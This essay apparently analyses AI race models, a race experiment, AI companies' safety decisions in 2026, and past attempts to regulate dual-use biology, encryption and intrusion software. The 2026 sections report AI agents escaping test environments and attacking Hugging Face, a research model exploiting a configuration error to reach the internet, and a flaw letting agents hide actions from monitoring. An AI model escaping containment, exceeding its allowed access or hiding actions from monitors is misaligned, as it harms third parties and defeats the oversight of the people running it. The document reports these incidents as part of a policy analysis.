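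### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of a race to build powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

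Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best one leads the runner-up by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping below s − d. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − d to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader then succeeds with probability s. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

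s − d = (1 − e)s

which gives s = d/e. If the leader is any safer than that, the runner-up does better by cutting its own safety and winning. So the leader settles at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.1, the leader can maintain total safety. In the first case, the leader's expected payoff is 0.2 and the runner-up's is 0.1. If the runner-up had conceded and the leader had taken every precaution, their payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. But a runner-up facing a perfectly safe leader could win with a safety of just under 0.9, which is worth more to it than conceding.

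In this derivation, e measures how much the runner-up hates losing. If e is high enough, even a leader that bears its rival no ill will must cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front. Being careful does not help the leader unless it is also far ahead.

More teams usually increase the risk, and so, surprisingly, does more information. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own, a 33 per cent risk if each knows only its own, and a 42 per cent risk if each knows both. A team that can see a rival close behind has to cut its safety, but a team that knows no capabilities gains too little from doing so. With five teams, the risk is 60 per cent if they know no capabilities and about 67 per cent in the other two cases.

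The model has no data behind it, and some of its assumptions are severe. Each team chooses only once, so nobody can reward a rival's restraint or punish its recklessness. Each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, which can't be true of precautions that also make a product better. The model also assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another, though real disagreements are often about whether one company is more responsible than another.

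### What people do when a rival cuts corners

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a race of this kind with people recruited online. They matched the players in pairs and told each one to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

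In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was further ahead at the end also won 100 units, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

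With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players would each expect about 59 units if both always chose Safe, compared with about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player could gain by deviating from Safe play. In a nine-round game between two otherwise Safe players, one Unsafe move would win the whole prize at a 10 per cent risk, for an expected payoff of about 99.

From the second round on, the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no safer than those facing 60 per cent. Both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for players facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent. A player's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict Unsafe choices.

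The best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's last move. In a regression without interactions between the variables, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, raising a typical player's chance of choosing Unsafe from roughly 45 to 66 per cent. This result is fairly solid, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned beforehand.

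The experiment gives much weaker support to the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people reckless, than to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness. Each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and the result was statistically significant in only one version of the main regression (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate went in the opposite direction.

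The experiment also leaves out what worries people most about AI, which is that one company's carelessness could harm rivals or bystanders. In the game, a setback hurt only the winner. The players were also competing for just a few pounds over about 20 minutes. Executives with investors and a safety staff may behave differently, for better or worse.

### Why waiting alone buys so little

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) presents an economic model centered on shared danger. Three companies go through a "takeoff", which starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three hoped to gain. Safety research builds up over time, so a company that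 moves more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability.

A company that waits a month loses about 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the reward comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win the market. Its delay removes only the danger from its own work, which is a third of the total. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three companies would lower the sum of the monthly risks by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If the companies decided together, none would fall behind the others, so they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

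This difference has a large effect on the results:

| Scenario in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One company nearly stops and the other two respond | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Three companies race, but each must spend 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 53% |
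| A common rule that may delay the end of takeoff by up to 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Three companies compete, but speed does not affect who wins the market | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing companies finish in 18 months, while companies under the unlimited common rule take 69 months. A company that holds back alone achieves 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone, because its rivals also slow down somewhat. But that company gives up most of its chance of leading the market.

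These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research. Gan then used the model to work out how strongly the prize must depend on speed for companies to spend that much. If the danger at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no degree of dependence fits the assumed speed. The unlimited common rule nearly halts capability research, and progress continues under it mainly because the model assumes that installed compute doubles every six months regardless.

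The share of the extra risk attributed to the reward for speed also depends on the calibration. Removing that reward closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each company first counts the danger from its own work in full, the reward for speed accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The average is 65 per cent, and it drops to 44 per cent when the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Commercial rivalry and shared danger therefore both matter, but the model can't reliably show which matters more.

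In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### When restraint can hold

Companies can watch each other and change course, which the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could not do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms, which can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that, a disaster may permanently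 end both firms' profits.

Firms that race advance faster than safety research by 1 − g. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety research. When the hazard is below this value, both firms earn more if they both race, and permanent pacing breaks down. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, because a firm with a lead would sometimes slow down even against a rival that never does. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable. Faster safety research lowers both values, which makes restraint easier. For example, if α is 2 and β is 1, raising the speed of safety research, g, from 0.5 to 0.9 of top speed lowers the values from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

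In the middle range, the firms are in much the same position as the hunters in Rousseau's story, because each would rather slow down if the other did. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the leader expected its rival to catch up and then slow down too, it would slow down at once.

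When the hazard is low, better communication does not help, because the firms race by choice rather than through misunderstanding. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A danger that shareholders would accept could therefore still be far too high for everyone else. Only an outside authority, or owners who care about more than profit, could then slow the firms down.

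The two-firm model also contradicts *Racing to the Precipice* on whether information about rivals improves safety. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a model. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheat can build before anyone notices. In the middle range, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. Firms that interact repeatedly can use what they learn about a rival to check that a promise still holds, whereas Armstrong's teams could use it only to cut their own safety. Real companies are much more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so openness about unreleased models probably helps, though a company that learns how close its rival is may also feel more pressure.

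The experiment is consistent with both effects. Players could see everything their rivals did. They were more likely to copy an Unsafe move, but a Safe move also made a Safe reply more likely.

### What the companies did in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read it as a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless. According to Quartz, Amodei proposed transparency laws, chip export controls and gradual regulation to buy time rather than freeze progress.

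Anthropic rewrote its safety policy the following month and dropped its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is very close to the rule s = d/e, in which a company takes as much care as its lead allows. It is also the clearest case in 2026 of a company loosening a safety commitment because of competition.

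OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by contrast slowed down in the summer. In July its AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: this incident, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. But OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and began to release Astra on 3 September.

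Anthropic had incidents of its own, and its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training.

In September Amodei went further than he had in January, calling in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" for slower progress in capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the leaders of several rival companies soon expressed support, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Anthropic made one unilateral commitment, to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match it.

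Some critics suspected self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already at the front. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among competitors to develop more slowly looks a lot like a cartel, and Gan's common rule is by definition the one that maximizes the companies' joint payoff. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace, though it does not show that pacing is a bad idea.

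OpenAI soon had to pause again. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, so the company stopped training its strongest models. The company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

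The company announced this only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that evaluate AI safety, had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

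These pauses contradict the simplest version of the argument, in which no company can risk stopping unless its rivals do. OpenAI stopped twice without waiting for anyone. But a company whose model escapes and attacks other businesses may itself face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Competition does the most damage where the harm falls on others, and the pauses are little evidence of what companies do in those cases. The pauses were also brief. At Gan's rate of 8.3 points a month, a delay of 11 days at all three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 per cent. This estimate leaves out the holes that OpenAI closed, and closing them may well have been the main benefit.

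### What the White House Accord changes

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company promises four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological threats
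- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. According to its text, it may make sense to write the steps into law over time, but the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

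Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, since companies choose their own speed and the accord does not restrict that choice. Gan's estimates of the effects of audits are more informative. If audits made safety research 25 per cent more productive and companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the companies would feel safer and speed up, so it would fall only to 66 per cent. If audits instead led every company to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, up from 5 per cent, the risk would fall to 54 per cent.

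Gan considers these gains small compared with those from a common rule. A fall of 21 percentage points would still be large if the original risk were close to 75 per cent. But it is doubtful that a company would increase its safety spending fivefold because of a voluntary audit whose results it need not publish.

The accord could help by making it easier for companies to monitor one another, which Gan's model does not cover. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back if they can see that their rivals are doing the same. Auditors who examined unreleased models and shared their findings could help companies notice sooner when a rival has raced ahead. The accord doesn't require this, and the regular meetings could raise concerns under competition law, but the companies would already have some of the arrangements they needed if they later agreed on a pace.

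### Should a careful company race?

The case for racing starts from the belief that somebody will build the most capable models whatever a careful company does. If so, it is better for the careful company to lead. A leader can use part of its lead to work on safety, study dangerous abilities before others have them, and influence industry norms. A company that drops out can do very little of this.

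Opponents reply that leads are too short to be very useful. The careful company cuts its own safety to get in front, and a rival catches up before the company has used the time it gained. Its presence also intensifies the race. In Gan's model, adding a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent, because each company has more rivals to beat and controls less of the total danger. The model assumes that all the companies are equally careful, so the comparison is not quite fair to a more careful one. But a company that joins a race because it is more responsible than the others has to be a good deal more responsible to make up for the extra pressure.

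The events of 2026 give some support to the case for racing. In August, OpenAI slowed down before Astra was on the market, partly because of what the model might be able to do. A company without a frontier model would not have faced that decision. Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators led its main rival to make a matching one. People in the experiment also tended to answer a Safe move with a Safe move. A careful company at the front may have real influence on the others by example, if they believe it.

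Other events count against it. Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, weakened its pledge in February because it might not be far enough ahead. Mythos gave it a lead in hacking ability, but that lead was probably short, since OpenAI had its preliminary evidence about Astra by August. The companies use different tests, so this does not prove that OpenAI had caught up, but it doesn't suggest a gap of years.

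Whether such a lead is long enough depends on how quickly safety research makes models less dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and finds that, without any safety research, the last model in its scenario would pose about 57 times the permitted risk. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to meet the limit. At the rate Gan assumes, each halving takes about eight months, so this would take almost four years.

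A leader that waited out an entire eighteen-month lead would gain a little over two halvings. Amodei hopes that pacing by everyone could add a year or two, which would give between one and a half and three halvings. Two years, added to the work companies would do anyway during an eighteen-month takeoff, would come close to the target, while a single company's lead would usually fall well short. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were twice as productive as Gan assumes, even an eighteen-month takeoff with a six-month lead would be enough, and the case for racing would look much better.

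## Dual-use research and attempts to draw a line through it

Safety research can also help a leading company compete, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably makes it a better product. Rivals can benefit too, since they learn that a dangerous ability exists when a test finds it. Biologists, cryptographers and security researchers faced the same problem earlier, and governments have tried several times to stop the dangerous part of their work while keeping the useful part. How hard it is to separate the two depends on what has both uses.

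### Objects, knowledge and skills

A factory can use the same fermentation tank to grow a vaccine or anthrax. A government can license the tank's sale, check who the buyer is and send an inspector to see where it ended up. The Soviet Biopreparat program showed how well a determined state can hide weapons work behind real vaccine production, but a tank still stays in one place and an inspector can count it.

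A health ministry could use a list of the mutations that help a virus spread to decide which wild strains to watch, but somebody else could use it to build the virus. Anyone can copy the list for free, and people who have read it can't be made to forget it. A censor can identify the lines to remove, but others who hear that somebody has succeeded will still learn that the experiment is worth trying. Even a lack of news can be a clue, as in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals and inferred that work on a bomb had become secret.

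A general skill is even harder to restrict than a text, because the harmful ability can't be removed separately from the useful one. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can usually find a way to break into it. A law can only distinguish between uses of the skill, so enforcing it requires someone to watch what skilled people do.

The scarcity of experts used to provide some protection. A good virologist takes many years to train and has a career to lose. An AI model may have some of the same skill, but anyone with access to its files can copy it in minutes. A company that runs the model on its own computers can look for misuse and refuse requests. It can do neither if it releases the model as open-weight, which lets anyone download and run the trained parameters.

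The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the American government, has had to define dual-use research in biology. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) separates dual-use research in general, which covers most of biology, from dual-use research "of concern", whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment. The distinction depends almost entirely on the word "directly", and in 2012 the board's members disagreed about whether it applied.

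### Permit the research, forbid the misuse

A natural proposal is to allow the research and punish anyone who misuses it. The law treats kitchen knives and chemistry lessons this way. This is clearly right for most knowledge, since few people misuse it, the harm they can do is limited and the police can often find them. It works for dangerous research only if somebody can also name the harmful uses in advance, tell them apart from protective work and keep the knowledge from people who would misuse it.

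Naming the harmful uses is difficult because researchers don't always know what they will find. In 2001 Australian scientists who wanted to control pests by making mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed many vaccinated mice. A rule against experiments meant to defeat a vaccine would not have covered this one, and a broader rule against any experiment that might have such a result would also have prohibited a great deal of harmless work.

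Protective work is hard to tell apart from an attack because it often begins by imitating one. To prove that a flaw is serious, a security researcher may write a program that exploits it, which a thief would find just as useful. An inspector can't tell from the code whether it was written to protect or to attack, so regulators tend to look at factors such as who pays for the work or who will receive the result.

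Knowledge is hard to withhold because other people can discover it too. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages. GCHQ had a practical method in 1973 but kept it secret until 1997. Academics in the United States, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea in 1976 and had the same practical method a year later, about four years after GCHQ.

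The proposal also depends on punishing the right person in time. Courts cannot undo a pandemic, and foreign intelligence officers have little fear of arrest. If the worst misuse is bad enough, a government will want to step in at publication or before the experiment, and it will then have to draw the line that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Bird flu and the American rules that followed

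In the early 2000s the H5N1 bird flu virus killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* recounts how two laboratories set out to find genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people.

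The NSABB reviewed both manuscripts in the autumn of 2011. It considered the main result important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But the details would help others make such a virus, so the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without them. Health officials would still have needed the details, and there was no secure system for sharing them with only the people who needed them.

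In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The board met again in March 2012 to review revised manuscripts. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's.

The majority thought the mutated viruses did not appear both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would give an attacker little immediate help. They also thought the data could improve the monitoring of wild strains, and that foreign partners would resent an American attempt to withhold health information. The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus seemed as dangerous as its parent, which was highly lethal to people. They doubted the benefits too, since natural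 viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread. A regulator judging a proposal has a much harder task than these 18 specialists, who had the finished experiment in front of them and still could not agree on what it enabled.

It is also unclear how much redaction could have hidden. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. A skilled team that knew the experiment had worked could have started from those known mutations.

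The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as a dual-use export, so he needed a licence before sending it to a journal abroad. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he did not comply, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012, and the paper came out in *Science* that June. His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015 because the employer had no case once it had the licence, according to slides from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The courts therefore never settled whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper.

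The advice to redact delayed two papers by some months but kept nothing secret in the end. The NSABB concluded that reviewers should look for such problems early in the research, before there is a manuscript. American policy moved in that direction, and research funding became the government's main tool.

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in its own laboratories, the American government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a microbe new or stronger abilities. The National Institutes of Health's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* limits the pause to work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, of which 10 later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.'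 Now It's Over*. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It gave officials 120 days to write the new rules, but they took more than 14 months.

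On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy banning federal funding for experiments that are meant to cause, do cause or carry a substantial risk of causing any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it infects and bringing back an extinct one. If an outcome is possible but less likely, an independent body reviews the proposal. Scientists who fail to report banned work may lose federal funding for up to five years.

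Unlike rules that name particular pathogens, the policy covers any biological agent that can cause harm. This closes gaps but makes its reach harder to predict. For example, virologists often adapt human viruses to mice to test drugs, which changes the range of hosts the viruses can infect. Whether the ban applies would depend on how serious the consequences could be. A footnote also directs reviewers to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and treatments, so a scientist has to judge the balance of good and harm before knowing whether the flat ban applies.

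Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the flexible wording is a strength because no list could cover everything that biology may produce.

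The projects stopped so far give the critics some support. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an odd main target for a rule about laboratory-made pandemics. The suspension continues until the funding agencies publish their own guidance and the review system exists. The policy's deadlines for these steps run from October 2026 to January 2027, so the lasting rules were still unfinished at the end of 2026.

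The policy leaves purely computational work alone unless it involves a country or organisation on an American list of concern. A scientist may use AI to design a dangerous microbe but may not use federal money to make it. This line is easier to see than most, because making the microbe requires materials and a laboratory. It also puts a heavy burden on the companies that sell made-to-order DNA, which have mostly screened orders against lists of known dangerous sequences. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. An American standard was due to require screening by function from 13 October 2026, but eleven days before that date Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared.

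The Microsoft team warned the screening companies before publishing and helped them improve their software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. An outside organisation keeps the sensitive data and decides which researchers may see it. The NSABB had called for such a system 13 years earlier, in 2012, when the flu researchers had none. Such a system works best when the people who need the details form a small, known group, as DNA suppliers do.

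### Encryption as a munition

For much of the Cold War, American law put encryption in the same category as tanks and missiles. Exporting it without the State Department's permission was a crime. This was fairly easy to enforce while encryption mostly meant machines for armies and embassies. By the 1990s, banks and online shops also needed encryption software, and companies wanted to sell the same program everywhere.

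The government usually allowed exports only if the encryption was weak, often with a limit of 40 bits on the key, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 university computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key, common in American products by then, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many possibilities.

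The rule applied even to people who had nothing to do with foreign armies. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and a short program called Snuffle. The program turned a hash function, a mathematical tool that anyone could export, into a cipher, which required an export licence. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California held that the American constitution protects source code as speech. Prosecutors also spent three years on a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the program as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

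In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which treated it as a dual-use good instead of a weapon. Many products still needed licences. In January 2000 the government dropped most limits on retail and open-source software, whatever the key length. Pressure from industry and the ease of getting strong encryption abroad probably influenced that decision at least as much as the courts did. People often give the Bernstein case too much credit for ending the controls. An appeal court sided with Bernstein in 1999 but withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the new rules came before it could do so.

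Export controls helped the intelligence agencies by slowing the spread of strong encryption. Most people use whatever protection comes with their software, so weak encryption in exported software left many foreign communications readable for longer, even though a determined opponent could find something better. The controls also left behind a weakness that exposed Americans as well as foreigners. In 2015, 15 years after the policy ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

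### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia but not China, that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 the group added an entry on "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The entry defined such software, roughly, as a program that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to take data or change how other programs run.

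The states controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They tried to avoid controlling the software itself, because that would have made a criminal of anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop. But "technology" included technical explanations, so a researcher in Berlin who found a flaw and sent a company in California an account of how to exploit it might have been exporting a controlled item. The entry therefore covered people working to stop spyware as well as those selling it.

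When the Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences to keep finding and fixing flaws. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the draft. The United States then asked the other members to change the entry.

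In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to respond to cyberattacks or to disclose vulnerabilities to the people responsible for fixing them. The United States didn't apply the revised controls until March 2022. The exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, rather than on whether an exploit is harmful. The recipient and purpose are much easier to establish when defenders already have a routine for reporting flaws.

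This is the most successful repair among the three cases, though the entry has had only a modest effect on spyware. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Other sales were legal. Israel, which is not a member but licenses similar exports, approved sales of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it on journalists and activists. A licence requirement lets officials refuse a sale, but they may approve it because they care more about good relations with the buyer.

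### When restraint held

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried about what they might create. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists doing open research complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with rules that matched the strictness of containment to the estimated danger. NIH turned these ideas into guidelines the following year, and loosened them later as the feared accidents did not happen. The guidelines lasted, with many changes, for half a century. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards.

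Several circumstances helped. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funders, who could make the promises conditions of a grant. There were no products yet, so nobody was losing a market. The scientists were mainly afraid of accidents, which would have hurt them and their staff first, and they could reduce that risk by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The pause lasted only about seven months before the conference, with a promise of permission at the end.

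The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret programme that would use the new methods to look for better weapons. Asilomar shows that researchers who work openly can restrain themselves when they all fear the same accident, but it did not restrain a programme whose leaders wanted the dangerous result. The flu researchers of 2012 also had the advantage of a small field with few funders, and their pause held for about a year.

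AI shares one of Asilomar's advantages, since only a handful of companies are at the frontier. But those companies already sell what they are researching, and they are funded by investors who expect growth. They also cannot yet offer each other a safeguard as simple as Asilomar's weakened bacteria.

### Safety research on AI

Much AI safety research tries to change or measure a general skill, so its results are likely to have more than one use. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which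 was more than 100 times as large. Later that year the company released ChatGPT, which used the same method, and its success drew heavy investment into the AI race.

Critics conclude that safety researchers helped speed up the technology that worried them. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, replied in 2023 that companies would soon have found some way to make models follow instructions anyway, and that researchers had to learn from simple methods before they could develop better ones. His reply can't be tested, but it is plausible because companies can make a lot of money from a model that does what customers ask. However, the same incentive means that companies will adopt any safety method that also improves the product.

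Measuring dangerous abilities can also publicise them. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is a set of difficult practical questions about laboratory work. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The result was a valuable warning to governments, but it also showed everyone else that a commercial model might help with such work. The test's makers kept the questions private to protect the details, but the scores are public.

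The dual-use problem became more acute in computer security in 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos helped defenders prepare, but every rival laboratory also learned from it what a model could now do. When OpenAI set agents to break out of its own research environments, it could repair its systems only because it had first produced the means of attacking them. Testing can also cause harm directly, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' escape had much in common with the laboratory accidents that led to the 2014 funding pause.

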